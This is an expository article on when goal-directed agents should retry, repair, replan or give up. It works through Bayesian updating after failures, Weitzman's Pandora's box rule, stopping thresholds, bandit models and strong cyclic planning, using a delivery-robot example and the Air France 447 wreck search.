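# Replanning, Persistence and Giving Up in Goal-Directed Agents

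## What counts as failure, retrying, replanning and giving up

Goal-directed agents, whether people, animals or machines, act on predictions, some of which turn out to be wrong. An agent whose plan has failed can try the same thing again, repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. Philosophers, computer scientists and operations researchers have studied this choice, mostly in separate literatures and under different names.

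In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James took the pursuit of an end by changing means as the mark of a mind. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card forever and never move round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accident, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and can change his path as often as he needs to. Similarly, air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, but a frog that runs short of breath there searches until it swims down and out under the rim.

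Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes much the same idea in terms of physical systems. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. A building crew and its site are one example, because if someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the crew rebuilds them in the morning. Another is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If a programmer overwrites the estimate during the run, the program still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

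Flint's essay has an example similar to James's card. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point, but a barrier across the slope stops it. If a robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can carry the ball over the barrier. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, since the ball with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. James drew a sharper line between systems that a barrier stops and systems that get around it, and he attributed mind only to the second kind. Flint's definition includes trees, which have no central mind but keep growing after someone cuts off their branches.

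Neither writer explains when the pursuit should end. James's frog finds the rim of the jar, and James does not discuss a frog in a sealed one. Flint acknowledges that every basin has an outer edge, beyond which the system no longer heads for its target. But an outside observer maps that edge, and an agent in the middle of a task may not know which side it is on. Flint also considers limiting his definition to a finite period, but only because every physical system eventually runs down. The definition doesn't account for the effort required or for what else the agent could do instead, so an agent that sensibly gives up after a bad setback counts as less robust than one that carries on.

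### A courier and a river

AI textbooks often use delivery robots as examples. David Poole and Alan Mackworth imagine one in section 1.6 of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, "Prototypical Applications". It has wheels, can pick things up, and delivers packages, mail and coffee around an office.

Suppose a sturdier robot courier has to take a parcel from its depot to a house across the river. Its map shows three routes. The main road and a slower riverside lane lead to the same bridge, and the third route runs downstream to a ferry. The robot sets out along the main road, but stationary traffic blocks its way some distance before the bridge.

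From there the robot cannot see the cause. A lorry may have broken down on the road, in which case the lane will work. Or the bridge may be shut, which would leave only the ferry, and that may not be running. The robot can also take the parcel back to the depot, where a human dispatcher can decide what to do with it.

### Goals, plans and policies

A goal is a set of states of the world, any one of which will do. For the courier it is every state in which the parcel is at the house. In notation, with S for the set of all states:

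G ⊆ S

When we say an agent has a goal, we also predict what it will do when circumstances change. The 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up every move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to any half-competent opponent. The same test applies to a courier at a blocked road. A courier that only runs through stored movements will sit in the traffic.

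A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent settles in advance:

p = ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩

The courier's plan is main road, bridge, house, and it contains nothing about standing traffic. A policy does better on that score. It is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might reach, including the states it reaches when something goes wrong. With A for the set of actions:

π: S → A

A policy assigns actions to states. Part of a driver's policy, for example, might be to take the lane if the main road is blocked and go to the ferry if the bridge is shut. For an agent with a complete policy, a setback is just another state with an assigned action. But a policy can only cover the states in the agent's model, and the world may produce others.

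An outcome probability measures how likely an action is to lead to a particular state. The probability that the agent ends up in state s′ after doing a in state s is:

P(s′ | s, a)

Expected value is the average of what the agent stands to gain or lose, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an agent that follows policy π from state s, it is the sum over every possible next state s′ of:

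P(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the reward for the step, which can be negative, V(s′) is the expected value from the next state onwards, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts these pieces together. It is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action:

MDP = (S, A, P, R)

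*12.5 Decision Processes*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, works through a small MDP in which Sam chooses each weekend between partying and resting. When Sam is healthy, partying is worth 10 and resting 7; when Sam is sick, partying is worth 2 and resting 0. Partying therefore gives the higher immediate reward in either state. But when Sam is sick, partying leaves only a one in ten chance of being healthy the next weekend, compared with one in two for resting. With γ at 0.8, resting while sick has a long-run value of 23.81, compared with 22.0 for partying. The best policy is to party when healthy, despite a 30 per cent chance of falling ill, and to rest when sick. The policy therefore specifies how to respond to the setback before it happens.

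Poole and Mackworth represent success as a reward for entering a stopping state, which no further action can change. Giving up can be represented the same way, as an action that leads to a stopping state with a smaller reward. An agent with the right probabilities and the best policy for them would therefore quit at the right time. Much of the disagreement about persistence arises because real agents seldom have the right probabilities, or the time to compute the best policy from them.

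### Failures and their causes

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) distinguishes anomalies from predicted failures in hierarchical task network (HTN) plans, which break tasks down into subtasks. If the state the agent observes matches the one it predicted, the plan needs no repair. If the two differ, there is an anomaly, but the rest of the plan may still work. For example, a courier might reach a bridge ten minutes late and still be able to cross it. A predicted failure is more serious, because the agent traces the rest of the plan forward from its actual state and finds a task it will not be able to complete as planned, or an action whose preconditions will not hold when its turn comes. One algorithm in the comparison has to replan after every anomaly, and when no failure is predicted, it can produce the same plan it already had.

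When a plan does fail, the cause may be bad luck, model error or a goal that the agent cannot reach.

Bad luck is an unwelcome outcome that occurs even though the predictions were right. Poole and Mackworth describe a robot on a grid that moves one square in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Even if the robot's model is perfect, three moves in ten go astray. Model error means that the predictions themselves were wrong. If the same robot had a damaged wheel, it might go astray six times in ten while its model still predicted three. A single move in the wrong direction is not enough to distinguish bad luck from model error.

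Whether an event counts as bad luck or model error depends on what the model allowed for. A shut bridge is bad luck if the courier's model gave it a small and accurate chance of being shut, but a model error if the model treated the bridge as permanently open.

A goal may be unreachable from the start, or an earlier step may have made it so. Planning researchers call a state from which the goal can't be reached a dead end. The agent also uses its model to judge whether the goal is reachable. If a planner searches every possible plan and none reaches the goal, it has shown only that the goal is unreachable in the model. A courier whose map left out the ferry would wrongly conclude at a shut bridge that there was no way across.

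### Four responses

| Response | What changes | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing; the agent repeats the failed step or plan | Tries the main road again |
| Repair | Only the damaged part of the plan | Cuts across to the riverside lane and keeps the rest: bridge, then house |
| Replan | The whole plan, which the agent computes afresh from its current state for the same goal | Compares all the routes from where it stands, and may choose the ferry |
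| Abandon | The goal; the agent stops pursuing it and takes the best alternative | Returns the parcel to the depot |

If the agent knew the cause of the failure, the choice would often be easy. After bad luck, it should retry if another attempt is worth the effort. If its model was wrong, it should correct the model, then repair the plan or make a new one. If the goal is unreachable, any further attempt is wasted. But the courier in the traffic knows only that it has not arrived. Its easiest repair, taking the lane, also relies on the bridge, which may be what failed.

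Researchers use these terms differently. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper by an author at an investment firm, does not treat retrying as a separate response. In its model, a disruption makes some of the plan's actions impossible, so repeating them could never help. Tewari defines abandonment as taking an outside option, such as handing the task to a human, giving up, or breaking the goal down differently. The last option keeps the same goal, so it is closer to replanning. Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), who built a system that combines planning and acting, use "Retry" to mean trying a different method on the same task, which is closer to repair than to repetition.

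Deployed software often chooses between retrying and replanning by convention. Tewari notes that some systems retry a fixed number of times and others replan after every disturbance. Neither convention accounts for why the plan failed.

Abandoning a goal can require planning. *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) distinguishes dropping a task, which needs no clean-up, from aborting it, which needs a plan for winding down. When a robot is told to abort, its goal has to change from finishing its current action to leaving the kitchen in a stable state. The courier is in a similar position, since it cannot leave the parcel in the road.

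### The main views

Bayesian decision theorists treat each failure as evidence about the chance of eventual success, and say the agent should stop when continuing is worth less than stopping. Researchers who plan with MDPs prefer to choose a response to every foreseeable outcome before the agent acts. Others in automated planning find it less work to plan as if one outcome were certain and replan if a different one occurs. Some philosophers of intention hold that an agent with limited time to think does better to keep its commitments and reconsider them only on some occasions. In robust optimisation, the agent does not trust its probabilities, so it looks for a plan that performs acceptably under every model it considers possible.

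Philosophers who write about grit argue that someone attempting something hard may reasonably demand stronger evidence than a bystander would before losing confidence in the attempt. Tewari and others argue that whether to change a plan depends on the burden of changing it, including the burden on people who were relying on the old one. If the police have closed the bridge with a barrier, the courier should arguably stop there and ask, even if it could find a way round.

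## Treating each failure as evidence

After a failure, a Bayesian agent revises its probabilities and persists exactly as long as continuing has a higher expected value than stopping. Stopping earlier or later would be worse by its own estimates. Anyone who thinks the agent should do otherwise has to argue either that its probabilities are wrong or that it should consider something besides expected value.

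### Bad luck or a bad model

Suppose an agent has a plan that works 95 per cent of the time if its model of the world is sound, and 5 per cent of the time if not. The agent is 98 per cent sure that the model is sound. Before it starts, its chance of success is:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.93

Then the plan fails. A sound model gave that failure a probability of only 0.05, while an unsound one gave it 0.95. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what happened, so the probability that the model is sound becomes:

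(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

After one failure, the chance that the next attempt works is about 0.70. After a second, it falls to about 0.16, because the agent's model now has only a 0.12 chance of being sound. One retry may well be sensible, but after two failures the agent should usually correct its model or find another plan.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a plan that works only half the time even if the model is sound.

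| Failures so far | Chance that the next try works, if the plan should work 95% of the time | Chance that the next try works, if the plan should work 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

After each plan has failed twice, the one that looked unreliable is more likely to succeed on the next try. The odds that the model is sound start at 49 to 1 in both cases. Each failure of the reliable plan divides those odds by 19, because that failure is 19 times as likely if the model is unsound. Each failure of the other plan divides them by only 1.9, so the model becomes more likely to be wrong than right after seven failures in a row. A limit of three retries for every plan, like those in some deployed software, would allow too many retries of the reliable plan and may allow too few of the other.

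A setback counts against an agent's model only if it was more likely under some other hypothesis. If so, it counts more the less likely it was under the model. Any particular hand of cards is very improbable, but it is evidence against an honest dealer only if a dishonest one would have been more likely to deal it.

An agent that gives its model a prior probability of 1 would attribute every failure to bad luck and could retry forever. If we put 1 and 0 into the formula above in place of 0.98 and 0.02, the answer is 1 however improbable the failure was. In *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses very small risks, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so an estimate should allow for errors in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. If an agent calculates that a plan has a one in a billion chance of failing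 and the plan then fails, a mistake in the calculation is a much better explanation than bad luck.

The search for Air France Flight 447 is a real case of this kind of updating. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, but searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find it. They then asked a team of analysts for a map of where it was most likely to be. As Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, the team represented the possibilities as 75,000 points on the ocean floor and revised the weight on each point after each failed search:

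new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − probability that the search would have found the wreck there)

The analysts did not assume that the searches had worked. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before they found any, which would have been unlikely if the search had been effective. The analysts therefore assigned a probability of 0.7 that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Ships had also listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. Because the crash might have destroyed the beacons, the analysts greatly reduced the probability that the wreck was in the areas the ships had covered, but not to zero.

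The 2011 search began at the centre of the new map and found the wreck within a week, in an area the ships had already covered. When investigators tested a recovered beacon with a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observed that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area already covered in their prior.

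Stone and colleagues believe that the failure to use a Bayesian method in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. They were judging their own method, and a single search cannot show how often it would do better than the alternatives. Because they had doubts about the beacons, they drew a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of it. In retrospect, they would have preferred to calculate a joint distribution over the state of the beacons and the location of the wreck, so that each failed search would have revised both.

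### Which plan to try next

An agent with several untried plans needs to choose what order to try them in. Suppose the courier is back at the depot with a new parcel. The table gives each route's chance of success and the battery charge that an attempt uses, whether or not it works. The ferry landing is close to the depot, so checking whether a boat is running uses little charge. The courier returns to the depot after each failure, and we assume for now that the three chances are independent.

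| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: main road | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |
| B: ferry | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C: riverside lane | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

It is tempting to try the likeliest route first. The courier would then start with A, pay for C only if A failed, and pay for B only if both failed. The average cost of that order is:

6 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 10.2

The best order is B, A, C, which has an average cost of:

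1 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 10 = 8.0

The courier has a 0.86 chance of delivering the parcel with either order. The second order has a lower expected cost because it tries the plans in descending order of success probability divided by cost. In 1975, Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane studied such rules for searches that can end at the first success.

To see why the rule works, take two plans, i and j, that come next to each other in some order. If i comes first, the pair costs cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ on average. If j comes first, it costs cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ. The first sum is smaller when:

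pᵢ / cᵢ > pⱼ / cⱼ

Swapping two adjacent plans doesn't affect the rest of the order, because the agent is still just as likely to reach the pair and just as likely to move past it after both fail. So whenever a plan comes directly before one with a higher ratio, the agent can save money by swapping them, and it can repeat this until the plans are sorted from highest ratio to lowest.

Trying the cheapest plan first would give the same order in this example, but not always. If the ferry's chance of success were only 0.05, the main road should come before it, despite costing six times as much. Sometimes an agent also can't choose the order freely. For example, it may have to buy a ticket before it can board. *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977) gives an algorithm that finds the best order under such constraints.

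The rule says nothing yet about when to stop trying. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, covered both questions with a model in which Pandora has a set of closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown reward, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open, the price z satisfies c = p(R − z), so that:

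z = R − c/p

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best reward she already has exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. When all the boxes offer the same R, she opens them in order of probability divided by cost, highest first.

Suppose a delivery is worth 15 to the courier. The reservation prices are then about 11.7 for the ferry, 5 for the main road and −5 for the lane. If the courier gets nothing for an undelivered parcel, it should try the ferry, then the road, and give up without trying the lane if both fail. If the dispatcher gives it 6 for bringing the parcel back, it should give up as soon as the ferry fails.

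Weitzman's model also shows that the best plan to try first may not be the one worth most on its own. In his example, a research department can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and a 0.8 chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. Yet starting with the second has a slightly higher expected value, 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the first, because the department can stop if the second succeeds and develop the first if it fails.

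### Plans that fail together

The courier's routes are not really independent, because both the main road and the lane need the bridge. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.8, and that when it is open, the road works 75 per cent of the time and the lane 62.5 per cent. The overall chances are then 0.6 and 0.5, as before. But a failure on the main road now changes the outlook for the lane. The probability that the bridge is open falls to:

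(0.8 × 0.25) / 0.4 = 0.5

The lane's chance of success therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. If the courier assumed independence, it would think the lane worth trying for any delivery worth more than 20, but after the main road has failed, the delivery has to be worth more than 32. The probability that all three routes fail also rises, from 0.14 to 0.19.

A shared cause can also change the order of the plans. Suppose the ferry cost 8 to try instead of 1. If the courier believed the routes were independent, it should plan to try the road first, then the lane, then the ferry. Once it takes the bridge into account, it should go to the ferry as soon as the road fails, because that failure makes the lane less likely to work.

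Finding out why a plan failed can be worth some effort. Suppose the road and the ferry have both failed, and the delivery is worth 40. Trying the lane without more information has an expected value of 2.5. If the courier could first check the bridge, perhaps through a traffic camera, it would use the lane only when the bridge was open, and the expected value would rise to 7.5. The check is therefore worth 5 to the courier.

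Stone and colleagues faced the same problem with the aircraft's two beacons. They estimated from previous crashes that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing within range had a 0.92 chance of detecting at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72. The analysts thought the second assumption more plausible and settled on a weighted average of 0.77. If they had assumed independence, they would have treated the silence as much stronger evidence that the wreck was elsewhere.

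When plans are correlated, there is no longer a simple rule for what to try next. Weitzman noted that a box may be worth opening early just for what it reveals about the others, but he saw no easy way to turn this into a rule. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) confirms that the simple method for independent boxes can miss the best solution, because the searcher has to balance finding a good box quickly against learning about the closed ones. The simple method may still do reasonably well. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) shows that it carries over to correlated boxes, with better guarantees than previous algorithms had on how close it comes to the best possible result.

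Sometimes the shared cause is the difficulty of the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can spend resources to think up new approaches and who divides their effort among the ones they have. Each approach may be valid or flawed. Valid approaches eventually work, but they take longer on average if the problem is hard, and the solver doesn't know whether it is. A lack of success may therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

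If the solver knew how hard the problem was, its best policy would be to spend a fixed amount of effort on each approach and never return to one it had dropped. When it does not know the difficulty, it should go back to dropped approaches. Suppose approach 1 has failed so far, and the solver moves on to approach 2, which fails as well. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against approach 1. In one of Wu's examples, equal effort on approach 2 without success raises the probability that approach 1 is valid from about 0.20 to 0.21. The increase is small, but the second failure also makes a new approach less attractive, so the solver returns to the old ones before doing the work of thinking up another. In a different example, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides its effort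 between the two until 2.25.

In Wu's model, the solver also never stops thinking up new approaches, provided that even a hard problem can be solved. After working on five approaches for a very long time without success, it is almost sure that all five were flawed, and failing with a flawed approach is not evidence about how hard the problem is. Its estimate of the difficulty therefore drifts back to its starting value, at which it was willing to think up an approach. If a hard problem is instead impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches that the solver will try.

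### When to quit

In Wu's model, the only downsides of effort are the delay and the resources each new idea takes. Most pursuits also use resources for as long as they continue, so an agent that may be pursuing something impossible needs to know when to stop.

Let p be the probability that the goal is possible. If it is, success arrives at a rate L, meaning that over a short time dt the agent has a probability L·dt of succeeding. If the goal is impossible, success never arrives. Success brings a prize V and ends the work, and until then the agent pays a running cost c. Over the next short period, the agent gains pLV·dt on average and pays c·dt. Working is worthwhile as long as pLV is at least c, and so the stopping threshold is:

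p* = c / (L V)

If the goal is possible, an agent that never stops trying is certain to succeed eventually, so p is also the probability of eventual success.

The agent needs to look only one short period ahead to decide whether to continue. p can only fall until the agent succeeds, and success ends the work, so if the next hour of work isn't worthwhile, no later hour will be either.

How long it takes to reach the threshold depends on how quickly p falls. Starting from a prior p₀, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a time t without success as:

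p(t) = p₀e^(−Lt) / (p₀e^(−Lt) + 1 − p₀)

Suppose the prior is 0.5, success arrives at a rate of 0.1 a day if the goal is possible, the prize is 100 and the cost is 2 a day. The threshold is 2 / (0.1 × 100) = 0.2, and p falls to that level after about 14 days without success. The next table compares stopping then with stopping at other times.

| Stops after | Probability by then that the goal is possible | Chance of having succeeded by then | Average net gain |
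|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.33 | 0.25 | 13.1 |
| 14 days | 0.20 | 0.38 | 16.1 |
| 30 days | 0.05 | 0.48 | 8.0 |
| 60 days | 0.002 | 0.50 | −20.1 |

An agent that stops at the right time still has a one in five chance of giving up on a goal it could have reached. Someone who knew the goal was possible might say the agent gave up too soon. But an agent that kept trying until it was almost sure the goal was impossible would lose money on average.

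The threshold is higher if the agent receives something for stopping. If this outside option is worth W and the agent doesn't discount later rewards, success is worth only V − W more than giving up, so V − W replaces V in the formula. If W is 20 in the example, the agent should stop after 11 days.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) derived the same rule in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* for a project that proceeds in separate periods. They also found that a more able agent should not always persist longer. A higher success rate makes each day's work more valuable, but it also makes each day without success stronger evidence that the project is hopeless. In the example above, an agent that worked twice as fast should quit after 11 days and one that worked half as fast should quit after 8, both sooner than the original agent.

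The calculation changes if an option can produce more than one reward. Economists study these cases as bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analysed a choice between a safe option with a known, steady income and a risky one that may be good or bad. A good risky option produces rewards at random times, and a bad one never produces any, so the first reward proves that the option is good. The model is called "exponential" because the waiting time for a good option's reward follows an exponential distribution.

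Here, trying the risky option may earn the agent a reward, and may also teach it that the option is good and worth continuing to use. An agent that considered only immediate income would switch to the safe option once the risky option's average income fell to the same level. A forward-looking agent keeps trying the risky option below that myopic threshold, because what it learns may be useful later.

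To see how much difference this makes, keep the same rate of 0.1 a day, let each reward be worth 100, and let the safe option bring in 2 a day. The risky option then earns 10 a day if it is good, and the myopic threshold is 0.2, as before. Now suppose the agent discounts future income by 1 per cent a day. Finding out that the risky option is good would gain it 8 a day from then on, which is worth 800 at that discount rate. At probability p, its chance of finding this out is 0.1p a day, so it should keep trying as long as:

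10p + 0.1p × 800 ≥ 2

The threshold is now about 0.022, and the agent reaches it after about 38 days instead of 14. An agent should therefore persist far longer with a venture that could succeed repeatedly than with a single delivery. Halac and colleagues point out that the stopping time in their model does not depend on how patient the agent is, because success comes only once and the agent has no further use for what it has learned.

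A success does not always prove that the agent is on the right track. In Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), even a bad option pays out occasionally. The agent's confidence that an option is good falls gradually while nothing happens and jumps when a reward arrives, but never reaches certainty. If a good option pays out once every 10 days on average and a bad one once every 50, a single reward raises the probability that the option is good from 0.2 to about 0.56. An agent close to giving up would then have reason to continue for some time.

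A group may stop at a different point from an agent working alone. When several people can see each other's results, each would rather let someone else run the experiments, and Keller and colleagues found that this leads to too little experimenting overall. Keller and Rady found an opposite effect when one success does not settle the question. At least one member of the group continues past the point where someone working alone would give up, because a success may persuade the others to resume and produce more useful results.

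### Costs the agent has already paid

After 14 days without success, the agent in the example has spent 28. That figure doesn't appear in the formula for the threshold, because the money is gone whether the agent continues or stops. Subtracting 28 from the value of both choices doesn't change the difference between them. Likewise, in Weitzman's model, what Pandora should do next depends only on which boxes are still closed and the best reward she has found so far, not on the fees she has already paid.

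This argument also applies to an agent that wants to stop because it has already spent too much. Suppose a project has cost 200 and its prize is worth 100. If spending 5 more would give the agent a 0.9 chance of success, it should continue, even though it will regret having started.

The past still matters in two ways. Past effort is evidence, since the 14 days of failure lowered p from 0.5 to 0.2. In Wu's model, the solver can calculate everything it should believe from a record of how much effort it has put into each approach. Past work can also leave less work to do. A courier that is nine-tenths of the way to the ferry has a good reason to go on because the ferry is now close, and a courier starting from the same spot would have the same reason.

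### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to this reasoning is that real agents don't have these priors. A real agent would not be given the 0.98 in the first example, and the result depends heavily on it. After one failure, the chance that the next try succeeds would be 0.93 with a prior of 0.999, but only 0.34 with a prior of 0.9. Few agents could tell which of these priors described their own model, but an agent with the first should probably retry and an agent with the second often should not. The stopping time also depends heavily on the prior. In the quitting example, the agent should stop after about 5 days with a prior of 0.3 and after about 28 days with a prior of 0.8.

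Some conclusions are much less sensitive to the exact probabilities. The courier should try the ferry before the main road as long as the ferry's chance of success is above 0.1, and the main road before the lane as long as the road's chance is above 0.3. An agent with only rough estimates can therefore often order its plans correctly, even if it cannot tell exactly when to quit.

Agents can also learn the probabilities as they go. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that a reservation-price rule remains optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search. Gergatsouli and Tzamos's version of the rule can work from samples instead of the full distribution of rewards, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of boxes. This helps only when samples are available. A courier can keep records of a road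 it uses every day, but a search team cannot repeat an air crash to sample where the wreckage falls.

Stone and colleagues relied on judgement for unique events. Their map combined three accounts of where the aircraft might have come down, and they chose weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 after talking to the investigators. They later decided that they should have combined the third account with the others differently. The probability of 0.7 that the surface search had been ineffective was also subjective. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, argues that the search needed such judgements and that Bayesian analysis lets analysts include them. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave them out, since an agent that retries, replans or quits acts on some view of its chances whether or not it writes the numbers down. It is a weaker reply to someone who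 doubts that any single number is justified and may prefer to choose a plan by its worst case.

The agent also cannot update its belief in a cause it has not thought of. The analysts partly got around this by allowing for "reasons unknown to us", but an agent that does the same has to decide how probable such reasons are and what it would expect to observe if they were true. In the courier's case, an unknown cause might affect one route or all three, and the best response to a failure would depend on which.

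Even an agent that knows all the probabilities may find the calculation too large. Weitzman observed that Pandora could in principle work out the value of every possible set of closed boxes, starting with sets of one and building up, but that this would be unmanageable with more than a few boxes. With 20 boxes there are more than a million such sets. His rule spares her this work when the boxes are independent, because she can then evaluate each one separately. An agent whose plans depend on the same bridge cannot count on that shortcut, because its plans are not independent.

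## Planning for every outcome in advance

An agent can plan for failure before it starts. If it computes a full policy, it has already chosen a response to each setback and never has to stop and replan.

### Reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost

The standard model for this approach is the stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which every action has a cost until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* introduced the name, although the problem already had three others.

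Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. At the goal, J is 0. For every other state it satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to. The agent chooses the action with the lowest total of its own cost and the expected cost of the actions that follow.

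Suppose the courier has crossed the river and is standing at the front gate of the house, which has a stiff latch. Each attempt to open it uses 2 units of charge and works with probability 0.4. If the attempt fails, the courier is still outside the gate. It could also go round to the back gate, which always opens, for 6 units. There are only two states, outside and delivered, so there is only one equation to solve:

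J = min(2 + 0.6J, 6)

If the courier keeps trying the latch, J = 2 + 0.6J, so 0.4J = 2 and J = 5. This is less than 6, so the courier should use the front gate. More generally, an action that costs c and works with probability p costs c/p on average if the agent repeats it until it works.

Computers usually solve larger problems by value iteration, which starts with a guess for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. From a guess of 0, the first four estimates for the courier are 2, 3.2, 3.92 and 4.35, and they keep rising towards 5.

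The best policy is to keep trying the latch until it opens. There is about a 0.6% chance that the first ten tries all fail. Even then, the courier is in the same state as when it arrived, so the expected cost is still 5 and the best action is still to try again. If the latch worked only a quarter of the time, the expected cost of retrying would be 8 and the courier should go straight to the back gate. Trying the latch three times and then switching is not the best policy in either case, because the model treats the probability as known, and a failure therefore gives the courier no reason to change its plan.

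Researchers call a policy proper if it is certain to reach the goal eventually. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) assumes, as is usual for such problems, that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

### Plans that may loop

Sometimes an agent knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Pistore and Roveri (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan for this situation. A weak plan may succeed. A strong plan is guaranteed to succeed, such as going round to a back gate that is known to be open. A strong cyclic plan succeeds by trial and error, such as trying a sticky latch until it opens.

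*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a strong solution if every course of events it allows reaches the goal, which means that none of them visits the same state twice. A policy is a strong cyclic solution if it can still reach the goal from every state it can lead to. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) compares a strong solution to a winning strategy against an adversary, and a strong cyclic solution to a winning strategy against nature.

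An adversary could hold the latch shut forever. Planners rule this out by assuming fairness: if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often. Endless retrying is certain to succeed under this assumption, but not without it.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has only one policy. The agent's first action takes it to one of two middle states. Its second action takes it from either state to the goal or back to the start. If the second action is fair, the policy is a solution even if the first is not fair. If only the first action is fair, the agent may keep visiting both middle states without ever reaching the goal. So an agent that retries a sequence of steps needs fairness only at the steps where it could otherwise get stuck.

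They also allow an action to be fair only under a certain condition. For example, a robot clearing blocks off a pile will eventually finish as long as it does not keep adding blocks.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains*, describe one version of fairness as the assumption that some unknown distribution gives every outcome a probability above zero. Whether a policy is certain to succeed then depends only on which outcomes are possible. A latch that opens once in a million tries meets this condition, as does one that opens four times in ten, but the courier would use 2 million units of charge on average to get through the first. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore not a good enough reason to keep trying.

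Whether outcomes are random or merely recur also matters for goals that depend on the order of events. In an example from Aminof and colleagues, an agent moves between left, middle and right, and cannot control which way it goes from the middle. Its goal is to visit the left end twice without visiting the right end in between. If the direction is random, the agent is certain to succeed eventually. If the environment strictly alternates between left and right, both outcomes occur infinitely often, but the agent never reaches its goal. When the goal is simply to arrive somewhere, the two kinds of fairness lead to the same result.

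In *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, Camacho and McIlraith consider what happens when the fairness assumption is false. They contrast pressing a lift button, which will eventually open the doors, with playing a lottery, where they say a particular number is not guaranteed ever to come up. The lottery is a doubtful example, because if the draws were truly random, every number would come up eventually. A latch rusted solid is a clearer example. The courier's policy was correct for a stiff latch, but it has only one action for being outside the gate, so the courier will try the rusted latch forever.

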